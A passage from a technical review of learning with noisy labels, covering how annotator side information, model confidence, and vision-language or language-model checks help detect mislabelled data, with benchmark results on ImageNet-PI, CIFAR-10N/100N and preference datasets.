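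The annotators gave 878 different answers across the 500 pairs. If an answer counts as an error when the annotators who gave it reject all their own explanations for it, 129 of the 878 were errors. The remaining answers averaged 1.5 per pair, so many pairs had more than one acceptable answer. If the other annotators decide instead, 236 answers were errors. Existing automatic detectors were much worse than people at separating errors from valid differences. GPT-4 did better than those detectors but still worse than people.

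An AUC depends on the same kind of decision, because someone must first decide which labels are wrong. The original release of RVL-CDIP did not define its categories, and its creators acknowledged that the categories overlapped. Larson and Leach had to write criteria before they could estimate that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, and different criteria would have given a different figure.

Models can also learn to reproduce the disputed labels. The best published model agrees with 98.8% of RVL-CDIP's original test labels. If 10.5% of those labels are wrong, the model can disagree with at most about a ninth of the wrong ones, so a detector that flags only disagreements would miss the rest. Predicting on held-out data may not solve this, because 35% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Peters and colleagues describe the general problem, in which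 a model and its annotators misread the same items and their agreement hides the mistake. For such labels, a project needs clear definitions and experts to check a random sample against them.

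## When models supply the labels and the side information

When a model labels a dataset, it can record its confidence with almost no extra computation, because it computes a probability for every class before it gives a label. ImageNet-PI, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, is the largest test of whether such records help.

### Sixteen networks as annotators

The annotators of ImageNet-PI are 16 image networks that had already trained on ImageNet with its usual labels. Each network relabelled every photograph as follows:

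1. Compute the network's probability for each of the 1,000 classes.
2. Draw a random temperature T for this photograph.
3. Divide the logarithm of each probability by T and apply the softmax, as in distillation.
4. Draw the label at random from the new probabilities.

The benchmark then draws one of the 16 labels to keep for each photograph. The side information is the network's confidence in that label, the network's number of parameters and its accuracy on clean test images.

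The temperatures follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 in the high-noise version and 2 in the low-noise version. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a husky a probability of 90% for "husky", 9% for "malamute" (a similar breed) and 1% spread evenly over the other 998 classes. The chance of drawing each label is then:

| Temperature | Husky | Malamute | One of the other 998 |
|---|---|---|---|
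| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 21.5% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.4% |

The mistakes depend on the image because the network's probabilities do. A husky is much more likely to be mislabelled as a malamute than as a chair. This dependence weakens as the temperature rises, and at a temperature of 10 the label is close to a random pick. Wang and colleagues' high-noise examples include a damselfly labelled "oboe" and a bull terrier labelled "cinema". Much of the high-noise version therefore fits Pi-DUAL's assumption that mistakes do not depend on the image.

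The benchmark is also unusual because the networks had trained on the same photographs with the correct labels, so most of the mistakes probably come from the random draw rather than from errors in the networks' predictions. A model that labels new photographs makes mistakes of its own, and its confidence is probably a less reliable guide to them.

### Accuracy on ImageNet-PI

In the 2023 study, an ordinary network reached 47.7% accuracy on the high-noise version, and distillation without side information reached 50.2%. The table gives the accuracy of the methods that use side information, with the same four kinds of signal as on CIFAR-10H.

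| Method | Original signals | Noise indicator | Observed label | Near-optimal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAM | 53.3 | 53.6 | 41.0 | 56.5 |
| AFM | 55.6 | 55.3 | 0.8 | 58.3 |
| Distillation | 51.0 | 50.6 | 39.0 | 27.5 |

The original signals did as well as a perfect noise indicator. Random identifiers raised TRAM's accuracy by only 0.6 points, probably because networks barely memorise the wrong labels in this dataset anyway.

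The near-optimal signal did not always help. On the low-noise version, TRAM scored 66.8% with it, compared with 69.7% with the original signals and 68.3% for an ordinary network. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues do not explain this exception. Distillation with the near-optimal signal was very unstable on the high-noise version, with a standard deviation of 22.7 points between runs.

Pi-DUAL did much better in the 2024 study:

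| Method | Low-noise | High-noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.2 | 47.2 |
| TRAM | 69.4 | 54.0 |
| AFM | 70.3 | 55.3 |
| Pi-DUAL | 71.6 | 62.1 |

Its 62.1% is also higher than TRAM or AFM reached in 2023 with the near-optimal signal. The two studies are similar enough to compare here because their results for AFM with the original signals differ by only 0.3 points. But a network of the same type reaches 76.2% with clean labels.

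### Why the gate was enough

Pi-DUAL's noise network is meant to fit the wrong labels, but on the high-noise version it predicted only 0.1% of them, which is chance for 1,000 classes. It would have had to memorise about a million labels from random identifiers, because the rest of the side information is little help in predicting which class a network drew. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of images and classes.

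Removing the noise network made no difference (62.3%), but removing the gate lowered accuracy to 47.8%, about the same as an ordinary network's. Pi-DUAL scored 47.0% when given only random identifiers, so the gain came from the content of the records.

Without the noise network, the combined logits are (1 − g) · f(x), where g is the gate's output. Suppose f gives "husky" a logit of 12 and every other class 0. The table shows the loss with an open gate and with a nearly closed one.

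| Observed label | Loss with g = 0 | Loss with g = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Husky (correct) | 0.01 | 6.3 |
| Oboe (wrong) | 12.0 | 6.9 |

Training therefore raises the gate for records that usually come with wrong labels and lowers it for the others. No part of the model has to fit the label "oboe". The nearly closed gate replaces a confident prediction with an almost even guess and makes the gradient on f's "oboe" logit 20 times smaller.

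The benchmark may also favour this design because ImageNet-PI's noisy labels were produced by dividing logits by a temperature. Multiplying logits by 1 − g has the same effect as dividing them by a temperature of 1/(1 − g). If the recorded confidence helps the gate estimate the temperature, the gate can undo much of the noise. Labels from people, or from a model that always gives its top class, don't depend on a temperature, so the gate would not have this advantage.

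### Confidence in a label and attributes of the input

At a temperature of 1, the network in the example has a confidence of 0.90 if it draws "husky" and 0.09 if it draws "malamute". The photograph is the same in both cases, so the recorded confidence adds information about which label the network drew.

Now suppose that another model looks at the photograph and adds the attribute "blurry" or "contains snow". This attribute is the same whichever label the annotator drew. If b is any fixed function of the input x, then

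p(ỹ | x, b) = p(ỹ | x), so I(ỹ; b | x) = 0.

Once x is fully known, b adds no information about the observed label. For example, the identity attributes in Civil Comments follow from the text of each comment.

A learner with 10,000 photographs doesn't extract all the information in each one. An attribute supplied by a model trained on millions of other images can add knowledge that the learner would need far more data to acquire. The benefit should shrink as the learner's data and ability grow, and it depends on the outside model being right.

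If one model labels everything and always gives its most probable class, the input x determines both the label and the model's confidence. The confidence can still help identify difficult photographs, but it no longer records a random event. If each photograph is instead assigned at random to one of several models, the record of which model labelled it adds information that x lacks.

### Vision-language models as detectors

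CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers that are similar when the text fits the image. It can therefore check a label without any record of who gave it, relying entirely on knowledge from outside the dataset.

The obvious method is to keep a label only if CLIP chooses the same class. In *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) found that over 99% of the labels kept this way were correct, but the rule threw out 36% of the correct labels in CIFAR-100 and about 40% of those in a collection of car models.

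Their own method, DEFT, learns two short text prompts for each class, a positive and a negative one. It keeps a photograph's label "husky" if the photograph is more similar to the positive husky prompt than to the negative one. DEFT trains the prompts on images paired with classes. Positive examples pair an image with its observed label, corrected by DEFT's own predictions, and negative examples pair it with a randomly chosen other class. At this stage, DEFT trains only a small number of parameters added to CLIP, because updating all of CLIP on noisy labels distorts what CLIP had learned. It then trains a full image network on the labels it kept.

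On CIFAR-100 with 40% synthetic, image-dependent noise, DEFT kept 95.3% of the correct labels, and 94.1% of the labels it kept were correct, so it caught about 91% of the wrong labels. Keeping the examples with the smallest loss caught about 86%, even though that method was given the true noise rate.

On real noise, the researchers measured only the accuracy of the final model. All the methods in this table started from CLIP.

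| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best other method | DEFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100N | 72.4 | 77.7 | 79.0 |
| Clothing1M | 69.8 | 72.1 | 72.4 |
| WebVision | 84.6 | 85.0 | 85.1 |

The gain over the next-best method is small on all three. Starting from CLIP made a bigger difference. Even ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP reached 72.4% on CIFAR-100N, while Pi-DUAL, which trained a smaller network from scratch with averaged annotator records, reached 64.2%. If a strong pretrained model exists for the task, using it probably helps more than using poor side information.

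For the real datasets, Wei and colleagues also required CLIP's prediction to match the label, so the final model can lose correctly labelled examples that CLIP misclassifies. Their detection results don't show how often that happens, because the noise in those tests was synthetic and unrelated to CLIP's mistakes.

### Repairing test sets with several models

Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, used four vision-language models to correct the labels of six test sets. Their method, REVEAL, looks for wrong labels and for missing ones, such as "man" and "boy" in a photograph labelled "forest". It combines votes from the four models, the original labels and two automatic detectors, Cleanlab (which uses confident learning) and Docta. They used Docta on only three of the sets. Each vote has a weight based on its source's estimated accuracy on 100 images.

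| Test set | Images | Labels judged wrong | Images judged to lack a label | Agreement with human checks | Best single model's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 38 | 1,325 | 97.6% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 552 | 6,083 | 88.0% | 75.5% |
| Caltech256 | 30,607 | 766 | 30,187 | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 6,546 | 35,147 | 56.9% | 66.4% |
| QuickDraw | 2,500 | 462 | 2,500 | 63.0% | 46.7% |
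| MNIST | 10,000 | 24 | 469 | 77.6% | 51.8% |

The counts of missing labels depend heavily on the score threshold. For Caltech256, the threshold was only 0.037, while a single vote from the weakest source was worth 0.784. Any one model could therefore add a label to an image, up to a limit of seven labels, and nearly every image got at least one.

It is also unclear how much the vision-language models contributed to the agreement with people. On CIFAR-10, the original labels had the largest weight, and both detectors had larger weights than any of the four models. Pang and colleagues do not report how well the original labels alone agree with the human checks. On ImageNet, the combined vote did worse than the best single model. Pang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because annotators in the human checks could confirm only two candidate labels per image.

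The models had biases much like those of human annotators. On CIFAR-10, Qwen gave the labels "bird" and "cat" too often, as Janus did with "horse". When none of the options fitted a photograph of a porcupine, Qwen answered "reel" instead of "none". These biases are a reason to store the model's name with each label, as a project would store an annotator's ID.

### Mismatched images and captions

Datasets of images and captions from the web contain some pairs in which the caption does not match the image. *Learning with Noisy Correspondence for Cross-Modal Matching* (Huang et al., 2021) introduced this as a problem separate from wrong class labels. Its method uses the order in which networks memorise examples to divide the pairs into clean and noisy, then corrects the labels for how strongly each pair matches.

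Later methods have mostly continued to rely on the model's own behaviour. *PCSR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first separates the pairs by the model's confidence, then checks whether the model's predictions for the suspicious pairs are stable. It replaces the text in pairs with stable predictions and keeps the other suspicious pairs in training with a loss that limits the effect of mistakes. The researchers report better retrieval on three image–caption datasets.

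Zhao and colleagues use privileged information as an outside reference to check whether an image and a caption belong together. If they do, both should fit the information they share; otherwise, at least one should not. The method estimates how well the image matches the caption and how well each matches the privileged information, then combines these estimates into a training weight for the pair. Zhao and colleagues report consistent improvements over earlier methods.

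How much such a reference can add depends on its source. Suppose a photograph of a dog on a beach has the caption "a man repairs a bicycle". Tags that a model produced from the photograph, such as "dog" and "sand", would expose the mismatch, but a good enough model for matching photographs with captions could find it without them. The title of the web page where the photograph appeared could add new information, because neither the photograph nor the caption determines it.

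### Language models as annotators

The same distinction helps explain when a language model is useful for checking text labels. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with simple rules on two tasks with shopping data. The model was better at finding products listed under the wrong brand because it had background knowledge about brands. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.833, against 0.721 for the rules. The model was no better at deciding whether two listings described the same product (0.948 against 0.950), because counting shared words was enough for that task.

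A language model's stated confidence can help people decide which labels to check. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) tested seven models on 1,097 descriptions of laboratory tests. High-confidence labels disagreed with the reference labels at most 5% of the time, while medium-confidence labels disagreed 33% of the time for Claude and 100% for GPT-OSS 20B. The paper proposes accepting confident labels that match the existing ones and having people review all low-confidence labels and any confident labels that don't match. But *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) notes that the calibration of language models' probabilities varies with the model, task and prompt, so a threshold chosen for one project may not work in another.

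Another signal is whether a model gives the same label when asked several times, though, as with people, this misses consistent mistakes. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) keeps a label only if it appears in at least four of five runs. If the runs are independent, a mistake that the model makes 30% of the time passes this test in 3% of cases, but one that it makes 95% of the time passes in 98%.

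A project can store the model's name and version, the prompt, the probability of the chosen label and the results of repeated runs. Nobody appears to have trained TRAM or Pi-DUAL on such records from language models, so the evidence that the records would help comes from ImageNet-PI.

### Preference data

Developers also use models to label and check the preference data they train chatbots on. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used Cleanlab to look for wrong preferences in two datasets. It flagged 6.1% of UltraFeedback, which a language model had labelled, and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, which people and models had labelled. The flagged labels are only suspected mistakes.

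*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways to clean four such datasets. One has GPT-4o score both answers and flags the label if the rejected answer scores higher. Another uses six reward models (models trained to score answers) and flags the label if most of them score the rejected answer higher. The table gives the average score that a separate reward model assigned to answers from Llama3-8B after it was trained on each version of the data.

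| Cleaning | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority of six, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

Removing the labels that the majority rejected gave the best score on every dataset. GPT-4o, as a separate judge, also rated this method above its own cleaning on three of the four datasets. The separate judge matters because a reward model might favour data that other reward models had cleaned.

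Flipping did worse than removal with both GPT-4o and the majority vote. When there are only two possible answers, flipping reduces errors if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong, so many of the flags may have been mistaken. But label quality does not easily explain some of the results. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the labels that all six models rejected halved the score, although those should be the safest to remove.

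Records about the annotators have helped less. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) weighted comparisons in six preference datasets by signals such as the annotator's English proficiency, signs of fatigue and agreement between judges. On four datasets, even the best signal had no meaningful effect on log loss, and on the other two it made predictions worse. One possible reason is that an unusual preference is often not a mistake. The experiments tested only weighting, so methods such as Pi-DUAL might still help.

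### When the checking model makes the same mistakes

Checking one model's labels with another works only if the second model is right where the first is wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The mistakes that more accurate models make may therefore be harder to find by comparing models.

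Suppose a model labels 10,000 four-option questions and gets 1,000 wrong, and a second model with the same accuracy flags every label it disagrees with. If the models' mistakes are independent, only about 33 wrong labels go unflagged. If the second model instead gets half of those 1,000 questions wrong too, and gives the same wrong answer as the first on 60% of that half, 300 go unflagged.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
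|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels flagged | 967 | 700 |
| Correct labels flagged | 900 | 500 |
| Precision | 52% | 58% |
| Share of wrong labels found | 97% | 70% |

Precision is higher with shared mistakes, so a team that audits only the flagged labels would think that the check had improved.

Using a different kind of model doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a model specialised for judging, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Passing uncertain cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains.

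Disagreement between models is still a useful sign that a case is difficult. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested models on 1,248 human-reviewed decisions about whether a source supported the claim that cited it. Where the models disagreed, none reliably matched the final human decision, so the paper recommends that people settle those cases. Agreement is weaker evidence that a label is right, especially when the models come from the same company, so people also have to check a random sample of the labels the models agree on.

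## When side information exists only as averages

Records about the annotators helped much less on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N than on CIFAR-10H. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues say this is because the records are averages over batches of images. The released files show that the times are roughly batch averages but the annotator IDs are not.

### What the two datasets contain

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected both sets of labels for *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers labelled images in batches and submitted the answers for each batch together.

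| | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|
| Images per batch | 10 | 5 |
| Workers per batch | 3 | 1 |
| Payment per batch | $0.03 | $0.07 |
| Average time per batch | 46.7 seconds | Under 90 seconds |

The official repository, UCSC-REAL's *cifar-10-100n*, lists three fields of side information: the images in the batch, an encrypted worker ID, and the seconds the worker spent on the whole batch. It has no field for experience, but one can count how many batches each worker completed.

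The copies in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, attach these fields to single images. Each CIFAR-10N image has three labels, three worker IDs and three times, and each CIFAR-100N image has one of each. The times come from the same files, so each one covers ten images in CIFAR-10N or five in CIFAR-100N, even though it looks like a measurement of a single label.

The worker ID is exact for every label in a submission, because one worker gave them all, but the time is a total that hides differences between answers. A total of 46 seconds could come from ten answers of 4.6 seconds each, or from nine careful answers of 5 seconds each and a one-second guess.

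The files for the "worst" version of CIFAR-10N don't record which of the three workers gave the selected label. Comparing it with the three individual labels doesn't always identify the worker, because two workers sometimes made the same mistake, and when the selected label is correct, all three gave it.

### Accuracy with better signals

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues ran their four-signal experiment on these datasets too. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, and the CIFAR-10N results are for its "worst" version.

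| Side information | CIFAR-10N, TRAM | CIFAR-10N, AFM | CIFAR-100N, TRAM | CIFAR-100N, AFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 80.6 | 80.6 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| Released records | 80.5 | 82.0 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| Noise indicator | 87.9 | 91.2 | 62.4 | 66.4 |
| Near-optimal signal | 89.3 | 92.0 | 67.4 | 70.2 |
| Observed label | 48.9 | 22.6 | 34.9 | 20.1 |

The images and observed labels were the same throughout, so they can't explain why the released records helped so little. With the near-optimal signal, AFM came within 1.5 points of the 93.5% that the same type of network reaches on CIFAR-10 with clean labels. On CIFAR-100N, it was still 7.7 points below the clean-label figure of 77.9%.

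The released records did not prevent memorisation on CIFAR-10N either. At the last epoch, TRAM scored 67.0% with them, compared with 67.7% for the ordinary network and 91.9% for TRAM with the near-optimal signal. On CIFAR-10H, by contrast, the annotators' records gave TRAM its largest lead at the last epoch. AFM did gain a little from the released records at the last epoch, 2.1 points on CIFAR-10N and 3.1 on CIFAR-100N.

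These results show that a better signal would help, but they don't show that batching made the released signal poor. On CIFAR-10H, Pi-DUAL relied mainly on the annotator ID and did just as well without the times. CIFAR-10N also has exact IDs, so its lack of per-image times may not matter much.

The way the "worst" labels were chosen is another possible cause. CIFAR-10H takes the worst of about 51 labels per image, which leaves careless annotators with almost no correct labels. CIFAR-10N takes the worst of three. Suppose a CIFAR-10N worker labels 200 images and gets 18% wrong, about the average rate, and the other two workers make independent mistakes at the same rate. The selection would keep about 30 of this worker's 36 wrong labels and about 37 correct ones (if we credit each correct label to one of the three workers at random). Knowing the worker's ID would not help much in telling which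 of these 67 labels are wrong.

Some CIFAR-100N labels count as wrong even though the worker was not careless. Wei and colleagues show photographs of a man holding a flatfish, where the clean label is "flatfish" and the worker chose "man". Even a perfect record of the worker's attention would not flag such a label.

### What averaging removes

A calculation can illustrate how much information averaging destroys when mistakes are independent. It uses an invented signal, not measurements from CIFAR-10N.

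Suppose a signal is 1 for every wrong label and 0 for every correct one, so that ranking by it gives an AUC of 1. Let 40% of the labels be wrong, and suppose a project releases only the signal's mean over each batch of n labels. Now take a wrong label and a correct label from different batches. The first batch contains 1 + B wrong labels and the second contains B′, where B and B′ count the wrong labels among the other n − 1 in each batch. Both counts have the same binomial distribution, so B′ is as likely to exceed B as the reverse. Counting ties as half,

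AUC = P(1 + B > B′) + ½ P(1 + B = B′)
= ½ + ½ P(B′ = B) + ½ P(B′ = B + 1).

For batches of 10, the last two probabilities are 0.190 and 0.170, which gives an AUC of 0.68. The wrong label raises its own batch's count by only one, while the other nine labels make that count vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.5.

| Labels per batch | AUC of the batch mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
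| 5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.56 |

For large batches, the advantage over chance is proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the batch size n halves it. Within a batch of any size, the AUC is 0.50 because every label has the same score.

Averages work much better when mistakes cluster. Suppose half of the workers are wrong 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and each batch comes from one worker. The overall noise rate is still 40%, but the AUC for batches of 10 rises from 0.68 to 0.88. Most of that increase comes from separating bad workers from good ones.

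Batch averages are as good as individual labels for estimating a worker's error rate. The mean of the averages from 20 batches of 10 labels equals the mean over all 200 labels. If the true rate is 20%, the standard error of the estimate is 12.6 percentage points with one batch and 2.8 with all 20.

Some groups of labels in CIFAR-10N are much worse than others. Wei and colleagues split the images at random into ten rounds of 5,000. In the fifth round, all three workers agreed on 70.0% of the images, and 30.4% of the "worst" labels were wrong. In the third, all three agreed on only 40.2% of the images, and 59.4% of the "worst" labels were wrong. Harder images are unlikely to explain the difference, because the rounds were large and split at random. Wei and colleagues suspect that more workers submitted careless answers in the third round.

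### Pi-DUAL with the released records

Pi-DUAL did gain accuracy on both datasets, but random identifiers account for much of the gain. Wang and colleagues report these accuracies with early stopping:

| Version | CIFAR-10N "worst" | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80.6 | 60.4 |
| Pi-DUAL, random identifiers only | 83.7 | 61.8 |
| Pi-DUAL, records only | 82.1 | 61.5 |
| Pi-DUAL, both | 84.9 | 64.2 |
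| Both, without the annotator ID | 84.0 | 62.9 |
| Both, without the times | 84.7 | 64.2 |

Identifiers alone gave 3.1 of the 4.3 points gained on CIFAR-10N and 1.4 of the 3.8 gained on CIFAR-100N. Adding the records gave the remaining 1.2 and 2.4 points. The gain from records on CIFAR-10N is uncertain, because results with identifiers alone had a standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs, but the gain on CIFAR-100N is well outside the spread. The annotator ID contributed more than the times, which added almost nothing.

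Random identifiers also helped the older methods. TRAM++ reached 83.9% on CIFAR-10N and 61.1% on CIFAR-100N, and AFM with identifiers reached 84.6% and 61.9%. On CIFAR-10N, Pi-DUAL beat AFM with identifiers by only 0.3 points.

Wang and colleagues conclude that Pi-DUAL performs comparably to methods without side information on these datasets. That depends on which results one compares it with:

| Method | CIFAR-10N, 2023 study | CIFAR-10N, 2024 study | CIFAR-100N, 2023 study | CIFAR-100N, 2024 study |
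|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80.6 | 80.6 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| SOP | 87.9 | 85.0 | 65.3 | 61.9 |
| ELR | – | 86.6 | – | 64.0 |
| TRAM and SOP combined | 88.5 | – | 66.1 | – |
| Pi-DUAL | – | 84.9 | – | 64.2 |

In the 2024 study, Pi-DUAL matches SOP on CIFAR-10N and beats it by 2.3 points on CIFAR-100N. Against the 2023 results for SOP, Pi-DUAL is 3.0 points behind on CIFAR-10N and 1.1 points behind on CIFAR-100N. The ordinary network scored the same in both studies, so SOP's scores probably differ because of how each study trained and tuned it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note that even their figures may be lower than those in the original SOP paper. On this evidence, a well-tuned method without side information is at least as good as Pi-DUAL on these two datasets.

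Combining TRAM with SOP raised accuracy over SOP alone by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10N and 0.8 on CIFAR-100N, compared with 11.7 on CIFAR-10H.

As on CIFAR-10H, Pi-DUAL didn't need early stopping, and its accuracy at the last epoch was the same as in the table. But SOP and ELR also lost little accuracy without early stopping, and SOP's even rose to 86.0% on CIFAR-10N.

Pi-DUAL+ has stronger competition on these datasets than on CIFAR-10H:

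| Method | CIFAR-10N "worst" | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|
| Pi-DUAL+ | 93.3 | 68.0 |
| SOP+ | 93.2 | 67.8 |
| PES (semi) | 92.7 | 70.4 |
| DivideMix | 92.6 | 71.1 |
| CORES* | 91.7 | 55.7 |
| ELR+ | 91.1 | 66.7 |

Pi-DUAL+'s lead over SOP+ on CIFAR-10N is smaller than the spread between runs, and DivideMix beats Pi-DUAL+ by 3.1 points on CIFAR-100N. The comparison may also favour Pi-DUAL+. Wang and colleagues took the other methods' results from earlier papers. All except the SOP+ results came from Wei and colleagues, who used ResNet-34. Basic Pi-DUAL scored 2.0 points lower on CIFAR-100N with that network than with its usual Wide ResNet.

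### Fitting a model to averages

Most theory on learning from averages concerns averaged labels, where the learner sees each input separately but only the mean label of each group, or "bag". One reason to release data this way is privacy, and *PriorBoost* (2024) explains that averages over large bags with little or no overlap can hide individual answers. CIFAR-10N instead has individual labels and grouped times, apparently because workers submitted ten answers at once.

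Some of the theory still applies. *Learning from Aggregate responses* (2024) distinguishes two training losses. A bag-level loss compares the bag's mean label with the mean of the model's predictions, while an instance-level loss compares that mean label with each prediction. The bag-level loss gives less bias but more variance. For a linear model, it needs only each bag's average features and average label.

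If the chance of a mistake is a linear function of response time, the average chance in a batch is the same function of the batch's average time. A project that has average times, and has audited enough batches to know their error rates, could therefore estimate how mistakes depend on time. With randomly formed batches of 10, data on 50,000 labels would give an estimate about as precise as one from 5,000 individual records. But to score a single label, the project would still need the response time for that label.

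The estimate can even have the wrong sign when each batch comes from one worker. Careful workers may take longer and make fewer mistakes, even though each worker's slowest answers are most often wrong. The batch averages would then make slow answers look more likely to be correct.

*Learning from Aggregated Data* (2023) argues that groups of examples with similar features give more informative averages than random groups. In the earlier example of annotators A and B, a project could release one average for A's 40 fast answers and another for A's 60 slower ones. This would preserve the full AUC, which a single average for all of A's labels would not. But smaller and more uniform groups reveal more about the people in them, so a project that averages for privacy has to weigh that privacy against more informative averages.

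### Options when only averages are available

The best option is to recover the original logs, if they exist. A platform may have stored the time of each click even though the export contains only totals. If it timed only the submission of a whole batch, the individual times cannot be recovered, but a project can still recover who gave each label and how each annotator answered before the majority vote.

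Individual workers' labels can be more useful than side information. In CIFAR-10N, single labels are wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote of the three workers lowers this to 9.0%. Wei and colleagues trained an ordinary network that reached 87.8% accuracy on the majority labels, 85.0% to 86.5% on single labels, and 77.7% on the "worst" labels. Voting reduced the noise less in a pilot for CIFAR-100N, so it cannot replace expert checks when many workers find the same classes difficult.

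Averages are also enough to choose which batches to audit first. Checking the first worker's label for every image in the third round of CIFAR-10N would uncover 1,187 mistakes, compared with about 860 in an average round. The low agreement between workers would identify that round without any clean labels.

Looking for very short batch times finds far fewer mistakes. At most 0.2% of the 15,000 submissions took under 10 seconds, which is about 30 submissions containing 300 labels. Even if all 300 were wrong, they would make up only about 1% of the mistakes in CIFAR-10N.

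An audit can target smaller groups than whole batches when each image has several labels. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) divides CIFAR-10N into 40 groups by the submitted class and how far two other workers agree with it. The predicted error rate starts at 50% in every group and changes as the auditor checks labels. The method needs no clean labels in advance, but the reported number of checks excludes the work of collecting the two extra labels for each image.

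The remaining option is to use a method that ignores the records. Both the loss from early in training and the gradient method of Li and colleagues rank wrong labels on CIFAR-10N far better than Pi-DUAL's gate does. For training, DivideMix is a strong choice on both datasets, though it requires training two networks.

It is worth choosing a method that researchers have tested on human mistakes. Wei and colleagues also trained on synthetic labels that had the workers' rates of confusion between classes but did not depend on the individual image. At the "worst" noise level, an ordinary network scored 9.0 points lower with the human labels than with the synthetic ones, while DivideMix lost only 0.3 points. A method's performance can also vary between datasets. CORES* reached 91.7% on CIFAR-10N but only 55.7% on CIFAR-100N, where an ordinary network in the same study reached 55.5%.
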